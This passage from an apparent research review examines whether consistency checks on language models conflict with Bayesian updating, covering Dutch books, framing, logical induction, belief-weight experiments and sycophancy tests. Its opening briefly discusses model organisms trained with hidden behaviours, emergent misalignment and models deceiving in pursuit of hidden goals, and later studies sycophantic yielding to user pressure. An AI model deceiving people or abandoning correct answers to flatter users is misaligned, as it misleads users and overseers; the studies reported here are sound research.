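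### How far artificial faults are a guide

A model that learned to agree with users from about 20 arithmetic problems may differ from one that became sycophantic through ordinary training. Fine-tuning that creates a fault can also change much else about a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 organisms that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules. On average, these organisms had lost about 14% of their score on a test of conversation. Retraining them with a different method recovered much of the loss. Their study was about tools for finding hidden behaviour, some of which worked better on the less damaged organisms. Damage could also affect consistency training, which relies on answers the organism writes itself.

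Small changes in emergent misalignment are especially hard to interpret. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, such as a taste for toilet humour. About 5% of their coherent answers still counted as misaligned, by nearly the same criteria that Africa and Mani used. The five answer-preparing methods lowered the misalignment rate by less than 2 percentage points on average, so a fall of that size may be weak evidence that a model has become less dangerous.

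Africa and Mani did not test models that deceive people in pursuit of a hidden goal. They expect such deception to be a stable fault, like sycophancy, and they hypothesise that consistency training tends to strengthen stable faults.

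## Does consistency conflict in principle with changing one's mind?

An answer depends on both the question and the evidence, so it is a function f(q, e) of a question q and some evidence e. A consistency check compares f(q₁, e) with f(q₂, e), the answers to two equivalent questions on the same evidence. Updating concerns the difference between f(q, e₁) and f(q, e₂), the answers to one question on different evidence. The bridge forecasts from the first section allow both comparisons:

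| Evidence | Finished by 30 June? | Still unfinished on 1 July? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the inspector's report | 70% | 30% |
| After a report of a welding fault | 44% | 56% |

Consistency requires each row to add up to 100%, and correct updating requires the numbers in each column to change according to Bayes' rule. The model in the first section that kept its 70% and 30% after the report meets the first requirement but not the second.

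An ideal Bayesian reasoner gets both right. This reasoner has a single probability distribution P and answers f(q, e) = P(A | e), where A is the event that the question asks about. Two wordings of a question concern the same event, so they get the same answer. The answers to a question and its negation add up to 1, whatever the evidence:

P(A | e) + P(not A | e) = [P(A and e) + P(not A and e)] / P(e) = 1

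Consistency and updating therefore don't conflict in principle. But real conflicts arise where a language model lacks two advantages that the ideal reasoner has. The ideal reasoner receives the question and the evidence separately, while a prompt mixes them together. It also knows every logical connection between questions, including those nobody has discovered yet.

### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

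Consistency also limits how a reasoner can expect their own forecasts to change. Under the expected-evidence rule, which was one of the forecasting checks, today's probability must equal the average of the possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a murder mystery. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet did it should already be convinced today.

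A reasoner can still expect to change their mind. The bridge forecaster is certain to move away from 70% after the inspection, and a rise to 82% is more likely than a fall to 44%. Weighted by probability, the two changes cancel out because the fall would be larger.

### A Dutch book over time

The bets in an ordinary Dutch book are all placed at once. The philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller described one with two stages of bets, before and after some evidence arrives. It works against people who plan to update by a rule other than Bayes' rule.

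Suppose the bridge forecaster plans to stay at 70% even if inspectors report a fault. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of finishing on time given such a report is 43.75%, so the plan is 26.25 points too high. A bookmaker who knows the plan can offer three bets, each of which the forecaster will consider fair at the time:

1. Before the inspection, the bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket that pays 26.25p if inspectors report a fault. The forecaster puts the chance of that at 32%, so the price is 8.4p.
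2. Also before the inspection, the bookmaker buys from the forecaster a ticket that pays £1 if the bridge is finished on time. The price is 43.75p, and they cancel the sale if there is no report of a fault.
3. If there is a report of a fault, the bookmaker sells the forecaster a £1 ticket on the bridge being on time. The forecaster is still at 70%, so the price is 70p.

This table shows the forecaster's gain or loss on each bet:

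| Bet | No fault reported | Fault reported, on time | Fault reported, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.4p | +17.85p | +17.85p |
| 2 | 0 | −56.25p | +43.75p |
| 3 | 0 | +30p | −70p |
| Total | −8.4p | −8.4p | −8.4p |

The loss equals the probability of the evidence times the size of the planned error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the evidence has a probability of 20% and the person plans to move to 60% instead of 50%, so they lose 2 cents on bets of a dollar. If the person plans to move too low, the bookmaker can reverse the bets.

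The argument does not apply to everyone who refuses to change their mind. A forecaster who believes that fault reports have nothing to do with delays gives a 70% chance of finishing on time whether or not a fault is reported. Their plan to stay at 70% is then consistent with their own probabilities, so the bookmaker cannot exploit it.

The bookmaker also has to know the plan in advance, and the mathematics relies on assumptions about what evidence might arrive. In the bridge example, the forecaster will learn either that inspectors reported a fault or that they didn't, and nothing else. Gallow argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019) that such assumptions can fail, so Dutch books over time don't justify Bayes' rule. This is a serious objection to the general argument, but it doesn't help the bridge forecaster, whose situation meets the assumptions.

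The same kind of argument also seems to prove too much. It supports the Reflection Principle, which requires people to believe now what they expect to believe later, whatever the reason for the change. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* notes that this principle has many compelling counterexamples. For example, suppose a sycophantic model says 70% now but will say 40% after a user has complained three times. A trader can sell it a ticket on the bridge for 70p today, buy the ticket back for 40p after the complaints, and keep 30p. The model could avoid this loss by saying 40% today, but it should say 70% both times, because the complaints are not evidence about the bridge. A Dutch book over time therefore shows that something is wrong with a set of forecasts, but not which forecast to change.

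(A later section considers agents that deliberately keep to a policy they chose before seeing the evidence.)

### When a user's remark is evidence

Sycophancy tests typically add a user's remark to a question. The answer should change if the remark is evidence, but not if it is just part of the question's wording.

Suppose a model gives option A an 80% chance of being right and option B a 20% chance. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says the answer is B. By Bayes' rule,

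P(A | user says B) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

The right response is to keep answering A, with a little less than 80% confidence. A model trained for full invariance stays at 80% and so ignores the user, while one that switches to B overreacts, since A is still far more likely. A test that looks only at which option the model picks can't distinguish the right response from ignoring the user, and a test that requires the probabilities to match would count the right response as an error.

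How far the model should move depends on how reliable the user is:

| How often the user is right | Probability of A after the user says B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |

How much harm each of the two mistakes does also depends on the user. A model that always keeps A in cases like this is right 80% of the time, while one that always adopts the user's answer is right as often as the user is. With the user who is right 60% of the time, deferring lowers the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Ignoring that user doesn't lower it at all and makes the model's probabilities only slightly worse (an average Brier score of 0.160 instead of 0.156). With a user who is right 90% of the time, ignoring the user makes the model 10 points less accurate than deferring would. Full invariance therefore does little harm in a model whose users know less than it does,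 but much more in one that advises experts.

These calculations assume only two options. On a question with four, a user who is right 60% of the time is much better than chance. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they will say B in only 13% of cases where A is right. The probability of A then falls from 80% to 47%, and the model should switch to B. The calculations also assume that the user has information of their own. If the user's opinion comes from an article the model has already taken into account, it should move the model less, or not at all.

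Chua and colleagues used randomly chosen suggestions in their training data to reduce sycophancy. A random suggestion is equally likely whichever answer is right, so under Bayes' rule the model should ignore it, and full invariance is correct for those examples. The risk is that the model will also ignore suggestions from users who know something about the question, which a later section examines.

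### When the choice of words is evidence

Even a paraphrase can carry information if someone chose it for a reason. Suppose a site manager can truthfully describe a bridge as either "60% finished" or "40% unfinished". Managers worried about a delay might prefer the second phrase. If managers use it for 20% of bridges that finish on time and 60% of those that finish late, hearing it should lower a forecast of on-time completion from 70% to 44%, as the report of a welding fault did. Hearing "60% finished" should raise the forecast to 82%, so a listener who responds identically to these logically equivalent phrases is ignoring evidence.

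In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that logical equivalence is too weak a standard for judging whether a framing effect is irrational. The descriptions must also have what they call *information equivalence*, meaning that a listener can't learn anything relevant to the choice from which description the speaker uses.

Sher and McKenzie's argument builds on experiments about how people choose descriptions. McKenzie and Nelson (2003) asked people to describe a glass with water up to the halfway mark. People were more likely to call it "half full" if it had previously been empty than if it had been full. A listener can therefore infer something about the glass's history from the phrase, although it is equally true in both cases. Sher and McKenzie's own experiments provided further evidence that a speaker's choice of words reveals what they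 are comparing something with.

The same idea may explain the well-known finding that people rate ground beef more highly when its label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this explanation, in which "75% lean" implies that ground beef is usually less lean than this, while "25% fat" implies that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who knows little about ground beef would then have a good reason to prefer the first label. Another explanation is that the word "lean" brings favourable thoughts to mind. As Leong (2017) points out, this would make the effect an irrational bias, because the order in which thoughts occur to someone has nothing to do with the quality of the beef. We can't tell which explanation is right from the gap in ratings alone.

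A tester can remove this information by choosing the wording at random. If a coin toss decides between "60% finished" and "40% unfinished", each phrase is equally likely whether or not the bridge will be on time, so neither is evidence. Many tests of language models happen to meet this condition because they include every wording of every question.

But the prompt doesn't mention the coin toss, and it looks like one from an ordinary user who chose the words for a reason. Suppose one in ten of the descriptions the model reads comes from a tester with a coin and the rest come from site managers. Then 23% of on-time bridges and 59% of late ones will be described as "40% unfinished", and the right forecast is 48%, not far above the 44% that would be right if every description came from a manager. A model that responds to wording in a test may therefore be applying a habit that improves its forecasts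 elsewhere. The tester can check this by saying in the prompt that the wording is random. Any effect of the wording that remains once the model has processed that statement is an error.

The same problem affects studies of people. Tversky and Kahneman's students each read one description of the disease programmes, and some may have taken a statement about lives saved as a hint that the programme was good. A gap of 50 percentage points is too large to dismiss for this reason alone, but it shows irrationality only to the extent that the students had no good reason to treat the wording as evidence about the programmes.

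### When nobody knows that the questions are equivalent

The ideal Bayesian's other advantage is *logical omniscience*, or knowing every logical truth. The laws of probability require this, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A logical truth follows from every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so the ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of "1 + 1 = 2". Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, an ideal Bayesian must be certain of that without calculating it.

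People and language models can't do this. Consider again the question of whether 58,311 is divisible by nine, which is equivalent to whether its digits add up to a multiple of nine. Someone has added up the digits and got 18, so they are certain of the answer to the second question. But they are only half sure that the rule connecting the two questions is correct. If it is, the number is certainly divisible by nine. If it isn't, they have no better guess than one in nine. Their probability that the number is divisible by nine should therefore be about

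0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/9 ≈ 56%

This person gives 100% and 56% as answers to equivalent questions, so they would fail a consistency check. A bookmaker who knew the rule could make money from them. But given what they know, neither answer is unreasonable. If they then read a proof of the rule, they should move from 56% to 100%, although they have learned nothing new about the number itself. An answer therefore depends on how much the reasoner has worked out so far, as well as on the question and the evidence.

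The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that coherence should depend on what a person knows. On this view, a set of bets counts against someone only if they could tell, from what they know, that it is bound to lose. The person who is half sure of the rule for nines is then coherent until they learn the rule. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the laws of probability until someone finds a proof isn't enough, because a reasoner also needs to know what probabilities to give in the meantime.

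Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), treats logical facts more like ordinary evidence. He observes that it should be no more irrational not to know the first prime number above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress has. His starting point was a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised about Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein supported the theory in 1915 by showing that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But if scientists are already certain of some evidence e, then both P(e) and P(e | h) are 1, and Bayes' rule gives

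P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e) = P(h)

so the evidence can't raise the probability of the theory h. Garber's answer is that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory implied the facts about Mercury. What he learned was a logical relationship, "h entails e".

To allow for such discoveries, Garber treats "h entails e" as a separate statement with its own probability, and updates on it by Bayes' rule. Suppose a physicist gives a new theory a 30% chance of being true. They think there is an 80% chance it will turn out to explain Mercury's orbit if it is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. When they calculate that it does explain the orbit, their probability for the theory should rise to 53%.

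This seems to break the rule that logical truths have a probability of 1. Garber avoids that by defining coherence within a small language containing only the statements that matter to the problem. In this language, "h entails e" is a single unit without internal structure, so the laws of probability don't fix its value. He adds one condition to make it behave like an entailment:

P(h and e and "h entails e") = P(h and "h entails e")

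If h is true and entails e, then e must be true. Garber proves that a reasoner can satisfy this condition and still be uncertain about every entailment, except in the trivial case where a statement that is always true would entail one that is always false.

Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that this approach can't solve Glymour's problem and that standard Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticizes later versions, in which the theory only needs to make the old evidence likely. A more important limitation for consistency is that Garber's conditions permit almost any probability for an entailment, so although they show that uncertainty about logic can be coherent, they don't determine how sure a reasoner should be.

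### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a theory of how such probabilities should change as a reasoner thinks longer. They imagine a reasoner who publishes a probability every day for each statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. As in a Dutch book, each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow program keeps proving theorems.

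Traders bet against the reasoner at these prices. One trader might look at a statement and its double negation ("it is not the case that it is not the case that..."), buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. This trader doesn't need to know whether the statement is true, or even what it means. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains keep growing forever. For example, if the reasoner keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy one ticket a day and, once the proof appears, make 50 cents on each from then on.

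De Finetti's version of coherence rules out a sure loss to any bookmaker, including one who knows every logical truth. A *logical inductor* only has to avoid exploitation by traders whose strategies a computer can work out in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this weaker standard. Each day, the program combines a growing number of traders into one and searches for prices that limit how much the combined trader can gain. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and halves each day after that, so the total never exceeds a dollar.

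The inductor's probabilities are guaranteed to approach full coherence as the number of days grows without limit. The inductor is also guaranteed to learn many logical relationships long before it can settle the individual statements. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far longer to run on each new input. The inductor learns to give the three possible outputs for each input probabilities that add up to nearly 100%, even when it cannot yet determine which is correct. Similarly, if a fast procedure can list pairs of equivalent statements, the gap between the inductor's probabilities for the two statements in a pair shrinks toward zero as the list goes on.

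A logical inductor also obeys a version of the expected-evidence rule. Over time, its probability for each new statement approaches the expected value of the probability it will assign later. So the rule still applies, at least approximately, when a reasoner changes its mind through thinking alone.

These results guarantee little about any particular day. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, and it would still count as a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. No program can calculate in advance how long the inductor will need to become nearly certain of each provable statement, because such a program could also determine which statements are provable, and that is known to be impossible. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, presents it as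 a partial solution. Garrabrant and colleagues have no way to direct the inductor's effort towards the questions that matter for a decision, and they say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use.

The theory therefore provides no limit on the acceptable gap when a language model gives different answers to two difficult equivalent questions today. A more informative test is to explain to the model how the questions are connected and ask again. The person with the number 58,311 could pass the consistency check by averaging their answers and giving 78% to both questions, but if they understood the rule, they would give 100% to both.

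## Do models that give equal answers revise them equally when evidence arrives?

An ideal Bayesian who gives equal answers to two equivalent questions will still give equal answers after new evidence arrives, but a language model may not, and we can't tell from its current answers whether it will.

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at first (a *uniform prior*). After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

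p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose a model predicts the chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, then dividing the first by the second. One head in two tosses gives 2/4, or 0.5. Twenty heads in 40 tosses gives 21/42, also 0.5. If the next toss lands heads, the first prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the *content* of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its *weight*, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. The two coin predictions have the same content, but one has a weight of 2 and the other 40.

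### Measuring the weight of a belief

Li and colleagues gave models beliefs about a coin in six ways:

- A *record* lists every toss in order.
- A *summary* gives only the counts, such as 32 heads and 32 tails.
- A *told rate* is a probability of heads reported by a source, along with how often that source has been accurate.
- An *instruction* tells the model to assume a certain probability.
- *Steering* adds numbers to the model's activations to imitate the effect of a record with more heads or more tails.
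- A *transplant* copies activations from the end of a record of 64 tosses into a record of 8.

The record and the summary are the most useful pair for studying consistency because they present the same evidence in different forms. The tosses are independent, according to the prompt, so their order carries no information.

After setting a belief, the researchers showed the model some new tosses, usually 16, of which either 25% or 75% were heads. They then fitted the model's new predictions to

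p = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence, κ is the share in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The number a measures how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, and S measures how much the new tosses affect it. With m new tosses, the weight is

w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight w is 64. A model that let the 16 new tosses count as much as the 64 old ones would have a weight of 16. Because the formula uses a ratio, a model that pulls all its answers towards 50% still has the right weight.

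### Sixty-four tosses worth between 9 and 151

The main experiments used nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Some prompts asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and others asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would treat these as the same question. The table shows how many new tosses the models weighted the same as 64 old ones. The correct value is always 64, and a dash means too few answers were readable.

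| Model | Next 100: record | Next 100: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

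The models weighted a record of 64 tosses as if it contained only 20 to 53, so they always gave new tosses too much influence compared with old ones. They weighted a summary as if it covered 9 to 151 tosses, so they gave new tosses too much influence in some cases and too little in others. Larger models did no better, with weights wrong by a factor of 2.5 on average in the three largest and 2.1 in the six smaller ones. On the next-toss question, the three largest models gave the record and the summary similar weights, but these were all too low, at 21 to 32 tosses instead of 64.

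Li and colleagues also made a more direct comparison in the six smaller models. They paired records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to next-toss predictions within two percentage points of each other, so a consistency check on these predictions would have passed every pair. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the prediction based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the prediction based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. The two moved equally only in Qwen3-32B.

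Predictions can move differently even when the weights are similar. Llama-3.1-8B gave the record and the summary almost equal weights on this question, but its revised predictions still differed. Its predictions from summaries responded more strongly to all the evidence, old and new.

A check on current answers would have caught some other failures. When Llama-3.1-8B read a list of 64 tosses, the share of heads in the list had almost no effect on how many heads it expected in the next 100. When it read a summary instead, its answer moved about half as much as it should have. Comparing the two answers would have revealed a problem without any new tosses.

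Even a line break could change how much new evidence counted. One test measured the probability that the model would write "heads" as the next item in the sequence. When 16 new tosses continued on the same line as the first 64, they had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B (S was 0.00). When they started on a new line, S was 0.36, compared with 0.20 for an ideal observer. The same change raised S from 0.18 to 0.76 in Qwen3.8-27B.

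The wording of the question mattered too. After Llama-3.1-8B was told a probability of heads, new tosses did not change its estimate of how many of the next 100 would be heads. When it was asked about only the next toss, the stated probability counted for only as much as 54 observed tosses.

### Why a model can have an answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that the models recompute their answer each time from the text in front of them, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. If so, the weight a model gives the evidence depends on what it recovers from that text.

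The steering experiments partly support this. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, steering could shift a prediction about as much as a real difference between records. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the steered shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the shift from real records. A passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the steered shift, so the tosses themselves must have removed it. But in Qwen3.8-27B, a steered prediction lasted longer than one based on a real record, so steering does not always produce a fragile belief.

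Transplants did not transfer a record's weight either. In Qwen3.8-27B, a record of 8 tosses was worth about 2 new tosses with or without the transplant, while the record of 64 was worth 21. In another test, the researchers prevented Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 tosses in a record of 64 when it made its prediction. The record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its original size, and its weight fell to 29%. The model had processed the later tosses with access to the earlier ones, but it apparently still needed direct access to the earlier ones when it made its prediction.

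Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When three models reasoned before answering the next-toss question, both a record and a summary of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses. The models typically wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a probability from the total. If they miscounted, the answer usually followed the wrong count. For Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 179 of 183 cases where the miscount affected the answer. Counting a long record took a lot of text, with median lengths from about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens.

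Some commercial models came close to the right weight. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of 67 to 72 tosses, and a summary of them the weight of 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon weighted both the record and the summary at 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted both at 66, but users can't switch off its reasoning. Outsiders can't tell whether the other two models also did some hidden calculation.

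These results matter for AI systems that replace a long history with a shorter summary to save space. A test might find that the system gives the same answers from the summary as from the full history, but the next piece of evidence could then change one answer much more than the other. Because the error can go either way, no fixed correction would work. Most real evidence is harder to summarise than coin tosses, where two numbers capture everything relevant in the record.

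### Coherent probabilities can still be wrong updates

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested coherence and updating separately. They first asked three models for probabilities of related future events. When they asked in separate conversations, they could usually construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked in one conversation, this was possible in 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. (Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts showed the same pattern.)

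They then gave models the task of identifying invented proteins from measurements. The prompt included the starting probabilities and the distribution of results for each protein, so a program could calculate the right answer. In one example, four proteins each started at 25%. A test result was about 29 times as likely from a protein called Xylocorein as from one called Nebulase, and practically impossible from the other two. These are the probabilities after the test:

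| | Xylocorein | Nebulase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 96.7% | 3.3% |

Without reasoning, the model picked the right protein but was much less certain than it should have been. Its probabilities still added up to 100%, so the answer would have passed a coherence check.

Filbry and colleagues also let models choose which tests to run, in the protein problems and in a game where they identified an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the correct answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program on the simpler protein problems.

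In harder versions, no simple formula gave the answer. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation it could not run, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and got within 1.5 percentage points of the correct probability for all four proteins. The earlier errors therefore came from carrying out the calculation, not from choosing the wrong one.

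### Updating on scientific evidence

In most real problems, nobody can specify exactly how likely each result is under each hypothesis. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used published biology data instead. One question was whether a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a particular type of cancer cell. The models were shown up to 16 related results and gave a probability. The outcome of an experiment they had not seen determined the right answer.

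The researchers measured the size of each update in decibans. An increase of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten, so it raises a probability of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to about 91% (10 to 1). If a model's updates are the right size, the odds that a hypothesis turns out to be supported should be ten times as high for hypotheses the model raises by 10 decibans as for similar ones it leaves unchanged.

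Every model overreacted. The researchers calculated the factor by which each model's updates should be multiplied to be the right size on average. For Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the factor was 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. They also trained several versions of this model, called Ibis0, to forecast accurately. The version with the best-calibrated updates had a factor of 0.89, close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. Another version, called the classifier, outputs a number instead of text. It had the best Brier score but a factor of only 0.41. A model can therefore make good forecasts overall while giving too much weight to each new result. Comparing answers to reworded questions would not reveal this, because a model can overreact equally under every wording.

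Two further tests did look for inconsistency. In the first, the researchers placed one strong result at different positions among nine uninformative ones. In the second, they presented a result that supported the hypothesis, an altered copy that pointed the other way, and then both together. They expected the effect of the pair to equal the sum of the two separate effects. In the table, a positive order effect means the strong result counted for more when it came first. Zero is ideal in both columns.

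| Model | Order effect (decibans) | Error on opposing results (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0 with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

The largest order effect, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 56%, came from the model with the best Brier score. A one-time consistency check can detect this kind of error by asking again with the evidence in a different order. The figures are averages, so effects in opposite directions could cancel out, and GPT-5.6-sol's result near zero does not show that order never affects its answers.

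The error on opposing results could be much larger. An error of 7.54 decibans would move a probability from 50% to 85%. But the effects of two results need to add up only if the results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. A scientist who saw two identical experiments give opposite results might suspect a mistake and trust both less. A small error in this test may therefore be reasonable.

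In an earlier study, extra evidence often made forecasts worse. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, gave seven models some measurements from each of 767 patient records and asked whether the patient had diabetes. They revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely those remaining measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second answer should have been. The typical gap between the calculated and actual second answers ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

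Some of this gap may come from poor estimates of how likely the measurements were, rather than from poor updating. But for every model except GPT-4o, the second answer also predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first, and that comparison doesn't depend on the likelihood estimates. The researchers read the probabilities from a one-letter answer with no written reasoning, so these results don't show how well the models could have done if they had been able to calculate before answering.

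### Acting against a stated belief

A model may also update its probability correctly and then fail to act on it. Pal and colleagues asked the same seven models to estimate probabilities for 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, then offered each model a bet at the market's price. If the price implies a 45% chance and a model's estimate is 60%, the model should bet that the event will happen.

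No model bet on the side its stated probability favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. GPT-4o and both Gemini models always bet the ideal amount on a fair coin, so an inability to calculate bets doesn't explain why the stronger models bet on the wrong side. Better-calibrated models, whose stated probabilities were closer to how often events actually happened, were sometimes slightly better at following those probabilities when betting and sometimes worse.

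The prompts may explain part of the gap. When betting, the models saw the market price and could form a new estimate, so they may have used a different probability from the one they gave earlier. The price is evidence, but moving an estimate part of the way towards it should make a bet smaller rather than reverse it. The sample prompt also included a worked example of a bet on "yes" but none on "no", which could have encouraged bets on "yes". A one-time check that asks for a probability and a bet together could detect the mismatch.

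*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* describes tests of both links, from observations to beliefs and from beliefs to actions. The researchers had three open models play games with hidden information, such as a simple form of poker. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model, to identify facts such as an opponent's strategy from the language model's activations. In four of five tests, the probe was more accurate than the language model's answers to direct questions. A check on stated probabilities can therefore underestimate how much information a model has.

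The probe also showed that, in a repeated two-choice game, Llama 3.1 70B updated its internal estimates by about the right amount early on but by too little later. By round 10, the match between the models' updates and Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial level, a decline that a check in the first round would have missed. The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from the activations, and those in the middle were the hardest.

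The models also played worse than their information allowed. In about 95% of games, choosing the best action for the strategy the probe identified would have earned more than the model did. That figure counts even tiny gains, but the overall loss was substantial. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

A simple predictor given only the history of moves identified the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe may mostly have been detecting that history. The probe's accuracy therefore does not prove that the models formed accurate beliefs and then ignored them. The models' stated beliefs are more direct evidence, and they too would have supported better choices than the models made.

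One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but were much less likely to choose it when it was labelled B. Swapping the labels confirmed that the letter was responsible, and an ordinary consistency check could do the same. Including the probe's estimate in the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably improve the models' results. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two possible actions but returned in games with three.

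## Does training a model to resist pressure stop it from learning from evidence?

Suppose a user asks a language model what Magdeburg is the capital of, and it correctly answers Saxony-Anhalt, a German state. The user replies, "I think the answer is Brandenburg. Are you sure?" The model should keep its answer unless this user is likely to know. Giving it up merely because the user disagrees would be yielding to pressure. Now suppose the model had answered Brandenburg, and the user had replied with the first line of the city's encyclopedia entry, which gives Saxony-Anhalt. The model should then update, which means correcting its answer because of relevant information.

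Many tests measure only whether a model yields to pressure. *BeliefScope* (2026) notes that sycophancy tests usually vary the pressure from the user while the evidence stays fixed. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged each correct answer from nine reasoning models eight times, for example by insulting the model, claiming expertise or suggesting a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B kept 95% of its correct answers through all eight challenges, and Claude 4.5 kept 48%. A model that never changed an answer would have scored 100%, even though nobody could have corrected its mistakes. The test therefore can't show whether GPT-OSS-120B was better than Claude 4.5 at judging challenges or just more stubborn.

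### Scoring both kinds of revision

*Wavering Oracles* (2026) measures selectivity, which is how often a model accepts a right suggestion when its own answer is wrong, minus how often it abandons a right answer after a wrong suggestion. A model that never changes its answer scores 0, as does one that always accepts the suggestion, and a perfect model scores 1. But a model that accepts 90% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts 50% of right suggestions and no wrong ones, so testers need to report both rates as well as the difference.

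Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, use signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two cases apart from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of right challenges that a model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

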